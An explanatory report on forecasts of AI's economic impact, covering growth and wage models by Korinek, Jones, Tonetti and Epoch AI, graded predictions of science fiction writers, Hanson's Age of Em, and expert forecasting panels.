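Automation raises wages at first because workers can concentrate on the tasks that only they can do, all of which are essential. But the same number of workers crowds into fewer tasks, so each extra worker there adds less. Once more than 70 per cent of tasks are automated, this second effect outweighs the first, and wages fall while output keeps rising. At 91 per cent, or ten elevenths, machines' share of the tasks equals their share of the combined workforce, which has ten machines for each person. Beyond that point, some people have to do the same tasks as machines, and they earn what a machine earns.

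With 100 machines per worker, that point would come at 99 per cent. Wages therefore depend on whether investment makes machines more plentiful faster than automation makes workers less scarce. But once machines can do every task, no amount of investment makes workers scarce again. The outcome for wages thus depends heavily on whether human tasks have a maximum difficulty. If they do, wages collapse when machines get close to it.

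### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh simulated the three scenarios from the essay and added a fourth, in which AI quickly automates a large block of work but leaves many harder tasks for people.

| Scenario | Time to AGI | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never | Grows about 2% a year | Rise roughly in line with output |
| Baseline AGI | 20 years | Growth climbs to 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before AGI |
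| Aggressive AGI | 5 years | Growth climbs to 18% a year, sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Never | Keeps growing as investment catches up | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

With their starting values, a collapse leaves wages about 64 per cent below where they began.

The 18 per cent long-run growth rate, which applies once machines can do everything, follows from four numbers that the model assumes: how much a unit of capital produces in a year (0.5), how much of it wears out (0.1), how impatient households are (0.04) and how strongly they prefer steady consumption (2). The growth rate is (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2, or 18 per cent. If a unit of capital produced 0.3 instead, it would be 8 per cent.

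An endless supply of harder tasks does not guarantee good wages either. With the same settings, if machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run. Wages grow fastest, by 18 per cent a year, when machines take over 9 per cent of the tasks. When machines take over 12 per cent, wages grow by only 12 per cent, and when they take over more than 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse.

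If the aggressive scenario is counted from the publication of Korinek's essay, AGI arrives at the end of 2028 and wages fall around now. The 2028 date no longer looks extreme compared with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but nothing like the simulated boom in output or collapse in wages has begun. The model assumes that firms use a machine as soon as it can do a task. Korinek warned that real firms could be slower, so the lack of a boom or collapse is better evidence against instant adoption than against rapid progress in AI.

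### What else would have to be true

Korinek and Suh then relaxed other assumptions, and some of the results reversed. In one version, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, which accounts for 10 per cent of income. Wages then peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years workers earn no more than machines. In another version, machines also do research, which makes both workers and machines more productive. If enough of the economy is automated, output accelerates towards infinity and wages rise with it, although workers' share of output shrinks.

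Society might also reserve some jobs for people. Korinek calls these "nostalgic jobs" and suggests priests, judges and lawmakers. If there were enough of them, wages would keep growing even after machines could do everything. A government could get a similar effect by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, the government would have to start doing this after about 14 years, and it would eventually give up almost all the output the economy could have produced.

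These results mean that a scenario in which machines do all the work while people live well on their market wages needs another assumption, such as faster research or many protected jobs, because full automation alone would not produce that future. Korinek also points out that replacing scarce workers with cheap machines causes both the boom and the fall in wages. A country where wages collapse for this reason could therefore afford to compensate its workers, though the model can't show whether its government would do so.

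### The bottleneck calculation

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, expects growth to be held back for a long time by the tasks that machines can't do, which he calls weak links. He points out that an ordinary desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). His paper *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) notes that computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

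Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much the weak links matter. If σ is 0.5, the formula is simple:

output = 1 ÷ (the sum of each task's share ÷ its productivity)

Suppose there are two tasks, each with a share of one half and a productivity of 1. Output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5), or 1. If AI makes the first task infinitely productive, its term drops to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2. Output therefore only doubles when half of all work becomes infinitely productive, but it rises tenfold when 90 per cent does and a hundredfold when 99 per cent does. In the two-task example, a tenfold improvement in the first task is enough to raise output to about 1.8.

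The calculation assumes that people who used to do the free tasks don't move to the others. Korinek and Suh let them move, so if half the tasks are free, twice as many people can work on each of the rest, which doubles output again. The limits depend heavily on σ, which Jones and Christopher Tonetti put at 0.3 in their estimates.

| Share of tasks made free | Workers stay put, σ = 0.3 | Workers stay put, σ = 0.5 | Workers move, σ = 0.5 |
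|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti apply the stricter version to real industries. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited productivity there would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. They count all mental work that AI might take over as a third of GDP. Unlimited productivity in that work would raise GDP by half if σ is 0.5, and by less than 20 per cent if it is 0.3.

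The limit disappears if σ is 1 or more, because enough of one task can then make up for a shortage of another. It also disappears if machines can do every task, because no bottleneck remains. Even where the limit holds, it restricts how large the economy can become, not how fast it gets there. A hundredfold increase over 20 years would mean growth of 26 per cent a year. Bottlenecks therefore rule out permanent explosive growth but could still allow decades of it.

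### Slow and fast versions of the same model

To find out how quickly the weak links might be automated, Jones and Tonetti looked at the past. They estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023 if they had automated no new tasks after 1950. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks had been automated in which year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

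They then used the model to project growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

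In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines ever take over the last 3 per cent of tasks. This eventually determines whether the economy stagnates or grows explosively, but the paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If Jones and Tonetti are right, economists can't learn from today's growth figures whether human work has an upper limit, the assumption that determines what happens to wages in Korinek and Suh's model.

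Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor replies from the optimists' side in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), having heard Jones speak and found much of the talk sensible. Bayesian Investor still expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, on the view that automation will come earlier than Jones allows. Both could use the same equations with different inputs for the timing of automation.

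### GATE and the missing trillions

Korinek and Suh assume a rate at which machines improve, but in Epoch AI's *GATE* model (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) that rate depends on the economy. Investment buys computing power and research. AI systems trained with more computing power can do more tasks, and copies of them work as "digital workers" alongside people. The extra output pays for further investment.

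Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and that it passes 30 per cent when AI has automated about 50 to 70 per cent. With its default settings, the GATE model gives growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. They added three assumptions that slow growth: AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and displaced workers can't switch to other tasks. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent when AI had automated 40 per cent of tasks.

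GATE's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's partly because its default setting is equivalent to a σ of about 0.6, twice theirs. In the simple calculation where workers don't switch tasks, making 90 per cent of tasks free then raises output about 35-fold instead of 2.7-fold. But Andrei Potlogea and Anson Ho found that a boom usually still occurred with much tighter bottlenecks, so σ can't be the whole explanation. GATE also assumes that every task can eventually be automated and that digital workers need no robots or other equipment. But it leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster.

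GATE's investment figures are already far above actual spending. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Actual spending on computing infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. In the model, a single planner invests for everyone's benefit, whereas real companies worry about competitors, regulation and being wrong. Potlogea and Ho can't say which of many possible causes explains the gap, but they take it as some evidence that the world invests too little. Concluding that GATE overstates the returns is at least as reasonable. Since investment drives the model's growth figures, those are probably too high as well, at least for the next few years.

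The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, praised its treatment of hardware and software. But he criticised it for using a single fixed number to represent the relationship between people and AI, since an AI system that assists experienced staff today might later manage or replace them. He also wanted more attention to the new tasks that automation might create. Epoch AI says the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its forecasts.

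### The same formula, ten times the effect

The economists who expect least from AI use simpler models. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, projects that AI will raise American productivity by 0.71 per cent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates use the same formula, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, which essentially multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the cost saving on that work. If AI affects 5 per cent of work and makes it 15 per cent cheaper, the gain is 0.75 per cent, but if it affects 30 per cent and makes it 25 per cent cheaper, the gain is 7.5 per cent.

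Acemoglu's objection to the larger forecasts is therefore mainly empirical: he thinks AI will profitably do only a small part of people's work within a decade. The formula is suitable for modest changes, but it contains no feedback from output to research or investment, so it could not produce explosive growth whatever numbers he entered. Potlogea and Ho doubt that anyone can be confident explosive growth is impossible, when a fairly standard growth model produces it so readily. Their argument is a good reason not to be nearly certain that it won't happen, but it doesn't show that explosive growth is likely, because the same model also produced the $25 trillion.

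*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 per cent. To narrow that range, economists would need to measure how easily one task can replace another, how fast firms automate work and whether any human task is permanently beyond AI's reach, since better algebra would do little.

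### Korinek and Jones together

In September 2026 Korinek and Jones, who had represented the fast-growth and slow-growth views respectively, published a joint model at the AI company Anthropic, where Korinek now works. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030. Users of an online version can choose how many tasks AI affects, how many firms adopt it, how much time it saves and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. Displaced workers must search for jobs in other occupations, so the model can produce unemployment, which Korinek and Suh's model could not.

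In the modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI, and unemployment is a tenth of a percentage point higher. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 per cent larger. In the extreme scenario, it is 32.4 per cent larger, but the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Workers as a group would still earn about what they would have earned without AI, because 45.2 per cent of an economy 1.324 times as large is almost exactly 60 per cent of the economy without AI.

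Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, welcomes this as proof that a falling labor share need not mean falling pay. That is right for total pay, but the total doesn't show who gains and who loses. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the fastest growth comes with the most disruption for white-collar workers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see AI's effects, but readers who distrust its assumptions can change them in the online version.

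Korinek nevertheless warns that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole (2026) in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*. But Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, argued that even millions of automated researchers might be slowed by the need to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results, which would be a weak link within research itself.

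Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and effect on productivity are growing. GDP may be the last measure to show which scenario is happening. The modest and substantial scenarios differ by less than 7 per cent of GDP even in 2030, and an oil shock or a recession could hide a gap of that size for years. The share of tasks that firms hand to AI should distinguish the two scenarios sooner. In the modest scenario, that share is only 4 per cent in 2030.

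## Science fiction and The Age of Em

Novelists wrote about thinking machines long before economists modelled them, and many people get their first idea of advanced AI from a film. An author can describe a future in detail without saying how likely it is, so it is hard to know how much weight to give an invented world. Researchers have tried to judge this by grading the serious predictions of famous science fiction writers. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson instead imagined one new technology and used ordinary economics and other social science to work out what kind of society would follow.

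### Grading Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, also discussed the real future in essays and interviews. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the small company Arb Research to score their predictions. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted thoughtful people who had become famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. This choice may still favor writers who predicted well, because those whose futures soon seemed silly were less likely to stay famous.

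Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and searched them for predictions that involved technology. Contractors marked each prediction as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated its difficulty from 1 (already widely known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend behind it). Karnofsky's tables cover predictions made at least 30 years ahead. Most of these had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

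The last two columns below leave out the unclear cases.

| Author | Predictions | Right, leaving out unclear cases | Right, counting unclear cases as wrong | Right on what technology could do | Right on its effects on the economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 66 | 44% | 35% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 325 | 47% | 40% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 67 | 32% | 28% | 41% | 19% |

All three were better at predicting machines than what people would do with them, although Asimov's 73 per cent comes from only 15 predictions. *Futurism's Track Record* describes the same weakness among futurists generally, who have shown little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences of a technology or which workable inventions will become popular.

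In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use phone screens to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw in the same year that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London. In 1960, however, he had imagined huge fusion-powered factories extracting metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right. Because he predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, elsewhere, that medicine would have conquered it, one of those two predictions had to be right.

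*Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) rates the three as not great but not terrible. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov and thought Heinlein's record poor. He concedes that there is no clear benchmark for a good score, since anyone can reach 100 per cent by predicting only what is nearly certain. The difficulty ratings are meant to correct for this, but the raters already knew the outcomes.

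Arb took no predictions from novels or short stories, so the study measures how well science fiction writers predict when they are trying to, not how often their stories come true. Asimov didn't claim to be a prophet. According to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*, he liked to recall "Everest", his story in which nobody would ever climb the mountain. It was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

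### Disputes over the grades

The software engineer Dan Luu thinks Arb and Karnofsky were too generous. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, but Luu counts them as misses. Arb also gave credit for statements that Luu would not call predictions, such as a claim that something "may well" happen. It marked one passage as "unambiguously right" even though the passage only asked whether computers would spoil professional sport.

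The table shows that the first complaint could lower the scores by only three to nine percentage points, even if every unclear case was a miss. The second complaint is more serious, because vague statements graded as correct raise the score, and recounting the same grades can't remove that effect. Arb offered readers five dollars for each entry they persuaded it to change. It had marked as correct Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, but one reader persuaded it to downgrade that grade.

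Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* later used OpenAI's model o1 to grade one of the Asimov articles Arb had graded. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article. The model found ten of them and gave seven the same score as Arb. This is weak support for Arb's grades, because the sample is tiny and Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's.

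Luu's own 2022 review covers people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judges their predictions strictly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who claims to have been right 86 per cent of the time, scored 7 per cent, or four out of 59. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein score much higher than these futurists even when near misses count as misses, but would refuse to grade many of the predictions Arb marked as right and would mark others wrong.

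Luu blames shallow knowledge and a habit of extending every trend. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and would be adding more than a year within a decade. The real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu found better records among people who knew one field deeply, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half his predictions right. But Luu chose these people from memory, knowing that they had done well, so we can't tell from them how often deep knowledge leads to good predictions.

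Hit rates also give every prediction equal weight. One of Kurzweil's few successes in Luu's list was his prediction that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. His most important prediction, human-level AI by 2029, was not yet due. It looked rash to most people when he made it, but Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that if AI transformed this century, Kurzweil would look prescient, though early. A forecaster can therefore get most of the details wrong and still get the most important prediction right, but a reader in 1999 had no way of knowing which of Kurzweil's predictions that would be.

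Karnofsky argues more broadly that forecasts of transformative AI deserve attention even if they are no better than Asimov's, because an even chance of something so important is enough to act on. He also expects them to be better, since the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them and stated probabilities. Luu replies that a probability adds nothing when it depends on a guessed number. Both points are reasonable, but we can't get the probability of a particular claim about AI from Asimov's average. His record mainly shows that thoughtful people sometimes make correct predictions 50 years ahead, which is a good answer to those who say that nobody can.

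### The fallacy of fictional evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to introduce people to advanced AI, more than half of them first asked whether he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that even people who know the films are invented make a mistake here, because they treat the plot as a historical case. When they hear that someone may build a very intelligent machine, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war, as if this had already happened.

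He argues in part that writers choose plots for interest rather than probability. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war that human heroes win against robots, but it would be dull to watch. A story also has to follow a single line of events. Its characters may be ignorant, but the writer can't write "I don't know" or give the hero a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and a crowbar with 20 per cent.

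Yudkowsky also argues that most of the work of prediction lies in working out which possibilities deserve consideration. Picking out one possibility from 1,024 equally likely ones takes ten bits of information, or ten yes-or-no answers. A future in which AI keeps people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, is one of vastly more possibilities. Yudkowsky estimates that picking it out takes about 100 bits, 98 of which are needed just to justify considering it. Someone who starts by asking "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped those 98 bits and is debating only the last two.

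Yudkowsky once caught himself making the same error. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a connection but did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was arguing about what had happened to a fictional person.

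He accepts that Vinge's choice might carry some weight as a sign of what Vinge believed. Arb's results suggest that it should not carry much. The three writers' stated opinions were right less than half the time, and a plot is a less reliable guide to the future than an opinion because the author also has to entertain. Yudkowsky relied partly on research in which brief glimpses of a word influenced people's judgements, and later attempts to repeat such experiments have often failed. His main argument does not depend on those experiments, and the forecasters made a similar mistake when they rated an invasion with a diplomatic break as more likely than the break alone.

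### What stories about AI tend to include

If authors choose futures for their drama, the same few themes should recur. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 works and sorted the themes into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
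| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people no longer need one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against us |

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal think control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A machine that does all the work is a servant while its owners control it, but threatens their place in the world if they lose control. Each of these hopes and fears would make a good plot because somebody stands to gain or lose a great deal. None resembles the British government's Slow Burn scenario, in which AI improves slowly and firms make little use of it, or the possibility that office jobs disappear because employers quietly stop hiring.

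The survey is a limited test of which themes fiction selects because it also included nonfiction. The same themes may run through both because novelists have influenced everyone else, or because people care about these things. A theme's being common in fiction is also no reason to dismiss it. Films about an AI uprising don't make one less likely, and economists take obsolescence seriously for reasons unrelated to novels.

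Cave and Dihal also claim that such images can affect how people develop and regulate AI, however far they are from the real technology. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* gives the example of a 100-page US Navy report that referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being. Dihal calls that "slightly terrifying", because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device. In many of his stories, a robot follows the laws and still does something its owners did not want.

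### The case for using fiction

Fiction's defenders often point to its successful predictions. An article from the University of Warwick credits science fiction writers with foreseeing smartphones and a connected world by extending the growth of communications and using physics that scientists already understood. But these are the successes people remember, and nobody appears to have counted the stories that got the future wrong, so fiction has no hit rate to compare with the one for Asimov's essays. A better argument for fiction is that it widens the range of futures people consider. Sarma and colleagues warn planners against settling on comfortable futures that merely seem probable, and a novel can make an uncomfortable one easier to imagine.

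An improbable story can still be useful if it reveals a question that nobody has answered. Science fiction prototyping, which Brian David Johnson popularised while working at Intel, uses stories for this purpose. A team chooses a technology, imagines an ordinary world that contains it, and writes about how it affects a few characters until one of them has to change course. The team then discusses what it has learned. Hospital staff, for instance, might write about a night nurse who disagrees with an AI system over which patient can safely leave intensive care. If they discover while writing that nobody has decided who has the final say, they have found a gap in the hospital's plans.

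Such methods have become popular among computer scientists. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore new technologies, with science fiction prototyping among the techniques. The number of papers rose from an average of two a year before 2021 to 15 in 2024, and more than a third were mainly about AI. Researchers used the scenarios to learn what people need, include groups who are rarely consulted, provoke ethical reflection, anticipate risks and explore reactions to a product before its launch. Only anticipating risks comes close to forecasting, and making predictions that could later be scored is not among the main aims.

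The French defence ministry hired science fiction writers and illustrators, known as the Red Team, to imagine threats that France might face between 2030 and 2060. It published some of their scenarios and kept others secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the stories changed any military plan. Most of the period the scenarios cover is still in the future.

### Hanson's world of copied minds

*The Age of Em* is about a single imagined technology, but it has no plot or characters. An "em", short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail and reproduce how its cells process signals, so the model would think and behave like that person. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap before anyone builds another kind of AI that can do most human jobs, and that at first nobody can redesign these minds very much. Ems are then psychologically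 human, so he can apply what social scientists know about people.

Hanson's most important conclusion is that wages would fall close to subsistence. In a hypothetical case, human lawyers charge $100 an hour and an em lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, energy and cooling. Because ems can be copied, competition among them would push lawyers' wages down toward $2.

1. The first em lawyer charges $90, wins plenty of clients and makes a profit of $88 an hour.
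2. That profit is a reason to make another copy, which takes moments. Raising and educating another human lawyer takes more than 20 years.
3. Each copy adds to the supply of legal work, so the price falls. While it stays above $2, somebody can still profit by making one more.
4. Copying stops when the price is close to $2.

Training adds almost nothing to the hourly cost of an em's work. If training the original costs $1 million and 100,000 copies each work 5,000 hours, training costs a fifth of a cent per hour. An em's wage therefore roughly equals the cost of keeping it running, which economists call a subsistence wage. As computers get cheaper, the wage falls further. Thomas Malthus described a similar process in farming societies, where population grew until wages could barely feed a family, but that process took generations.

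Human lawyers can't live on $2 an hour, so in Hanson's world humans stop working and live off their investments or, if they own nothing, depend on others. Most ems are copies of a few exceptionally productive people, because an employer who can hire the best lawyer for $2 an hour has no reason to copy an average one. Ems are poor, but an em living in virtual reality need never be hungry or ill, and a simulated mansion costs little more to run than a simulated hut.

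In Korinek and Suh's model, people also earn what a machine earns once machines can do every task. Hanson's assumption that human minds can be copied meets that condition for mental work, since a copy can do whatever mental work the original could. His argument also depends on competition. If a government limited copying, or if all the em lawyers agreed not to work for less than $50, wages would stay higher. Hanson expects such limits to fail because a few willing minds and a few permissive places would be enough to supply everybody else. That is convincing for legal advice, which can cross borders easily, but less so if the major powers agreed to enforce a limit.

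Unlike a novelist, Hanson gives reasons that a reader can check one at a time. For example, a reader who rejects the claim about unlimited copying can see that the prediction of low wages depends on it but the claim about virtual comfort does not. However, the book makes a great many predictions about how ems work, organise firms, form friendships and grow old, and many of these depend on earlier ones. Most concern society, the subject on which Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted worst. Economic theory may make Hanson's predictions more accurate than theirs, but nobody can score them because the society he describes does not exist.

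### Objections and Hanson's replies

Some critics doubted that ems would live like free workers. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, argued that their owners would copy the most docile minds and treat them as slaves. Hanson replied that very docile people are not the most productive in jobs that require initiative. He also thinks slavery would make less difference than it seems, because an owner would have to pay for an em's hardware and energy, and a free em would earn little more than that. This answers the economic point, but slavery would still matter morally because a free em could at least refuse a job.

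Others thought the ems were too human. If engineers can run a brain as software, they might soon remove its boredom or its need for rest, and after enough changes human psychology would be a poor guide to how ems behave. Hanson answers that brains are too tangled to redesign quickly, and that his description applies only to the period before anyone learns how. He expects that period to be short in calendar time, though it would seem long to ems that think much faster than people.

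The most important objection has turned out to be that another kind of AI would come first. Hanson had asked experts in several branches of AI how far their field had come towards human ability over the past two decades. Most said only a small part of the way, and at that pace human-level AI would be centuries away. This was an outside view based on the past rate of progress, and it went wrong because the rate changed. Advanced AI has come from training models on huge amounts of data, which did not require scanning brains.

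### What still applies to trained models

Trained models can be copied cheaply, just as ems can. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its computers allow, which spreads the cost of training over all of them. If a model can do a lawyer's whole job, Hanson's four steps apply unchanged, and the price of legal work moves towards the cost of running the model.

The result again depends on competition. A company with the only model good enough for the job could charge nearly as much as a human lawyer and keep the difference between that fee and its running costs. GO-Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI, which would slow the fall in prices. But downloadable models only months behind the best would speed it up, because anyone with enough computers can run them.

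Hanson's assumption of human-like ability is harder to apply to trained models. An em can do everything the person it was copied from could do, from legal research to calming an angry client. Trained models are far better at some tasks than at others, so for now people keep the work that models do badly. Models may also surpass the best people in every field, whereas Hanson's ems stay roughly within the human range. His wage argument would still hold then, but his picture of who runs firms and cities might not.

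Most of what *The Age of Em* says about ems' private lives has little to do with trained models, which don't remember a childhood or save for retirement. But its account of wages can be tested now, one task at a time. If Hanson is right, the price of an AI-drafted contract should fall towards the cost of computing it wherever several companies offer the service, and the fees of lawyers who only draft contracts should fall too.

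## Expert panels: forecasts checked against events

Nobody can check Hanson's predictions about a world of copied minds until someone copies a mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, asks hundreds of people for numerical forecasts about AI, often for dates only months or a few years away, and scores the forecasts when those dates arrive. Enough questions from its surveys and similar ones have now resolved to give a first record of forecasters' accuracy. Most forecasters expected AI's abilities to improve more slowly than they did, and people with excellent records on other subjects were among those who expected the slowest progress.

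### A monthly panel

The institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and published the first results that November. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and typically spent 44 minutes on each of the first three. Superforecasters earn half as much and typically spent 90 minutes on each.

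People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Twenty-eight per cent of the experts who took part had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14 per cent of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies were less likely than others to respond. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results barely changed.

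Each survey has five or six questions. Some ask for the probability of an event. Others ask for three values of a quantity, such as the share of work done with AI, that the forecaster thinks it has a 25, 50 and 75 per cent chance of staying below. The institute writes the rules for settling each question in advance and pays prizes for accuracy, using scoring rules that reward honesty. The best-known rule of this kind, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and states a probability of *p* can expect a score of:

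0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*²

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance of happening gets an expected score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 50 per cent gives 0.25, and saying zero gives 0.30. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true belief.

Experts expected more from AI than the public did on most questions. The institute's own summary, *Introducing LEAP*, gives several comparisons.

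| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours that generative AI assists in 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars by the end of 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Chance that AI's impact by 2040 at least matches that of electricity or cars | 63% | 43% |

Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Economists, computer scientists and industry staff gave similar answers as groups, although individuals within each group disagreed widely. About half of the total spread in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between individuals, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

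### A predicted vote is not a probability

The panel's first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cancer cures on its own. The moderate one falls in between. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 28 per cent for slow and 23 per cent for rapid.

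At first the institute reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. Readers, including titotal, the critic of AI 2027's models, objected that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario, not how likely it was. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but who expects a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, should answer 20 per cent for rapid. The institute corrected its wording.

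Panellists forecast how the panel would vote in 2030 among three scenarios for AI progress. The vote will provide a result to score the forecasts against, since no statistical office will announce that progress was "rapid". But the score will partly measure how well people predict their colleagues' opinions. Panellists also have to choose one of the three scenarios, so "rapid" could win even if progress falls well short of that scenario's description.

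### What economists expect from rapid progress

A later survey asked for probabilities, but still of which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Their scenarios describe what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. The last two columns give each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth if AI progress is rapid.

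| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Growth to 2029 if rapid | Growth in 2045–49 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 47% | 14% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 42% | 13% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 41% | 41% | 18% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The median economist's overall forecast, with no scenario assumed, was 2.5 per cent for both periods. AI that surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks would therefore add only about one percentage point to growth, by this estimate. The AI experts' median for the late 2040s was higher, at 5.3 per cent, but still far below the 18 per cent in Korinek and Suh's model or Davidson's threshold of 30 per cent. Economists expected bigger changes in employment. Under rapid progress, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

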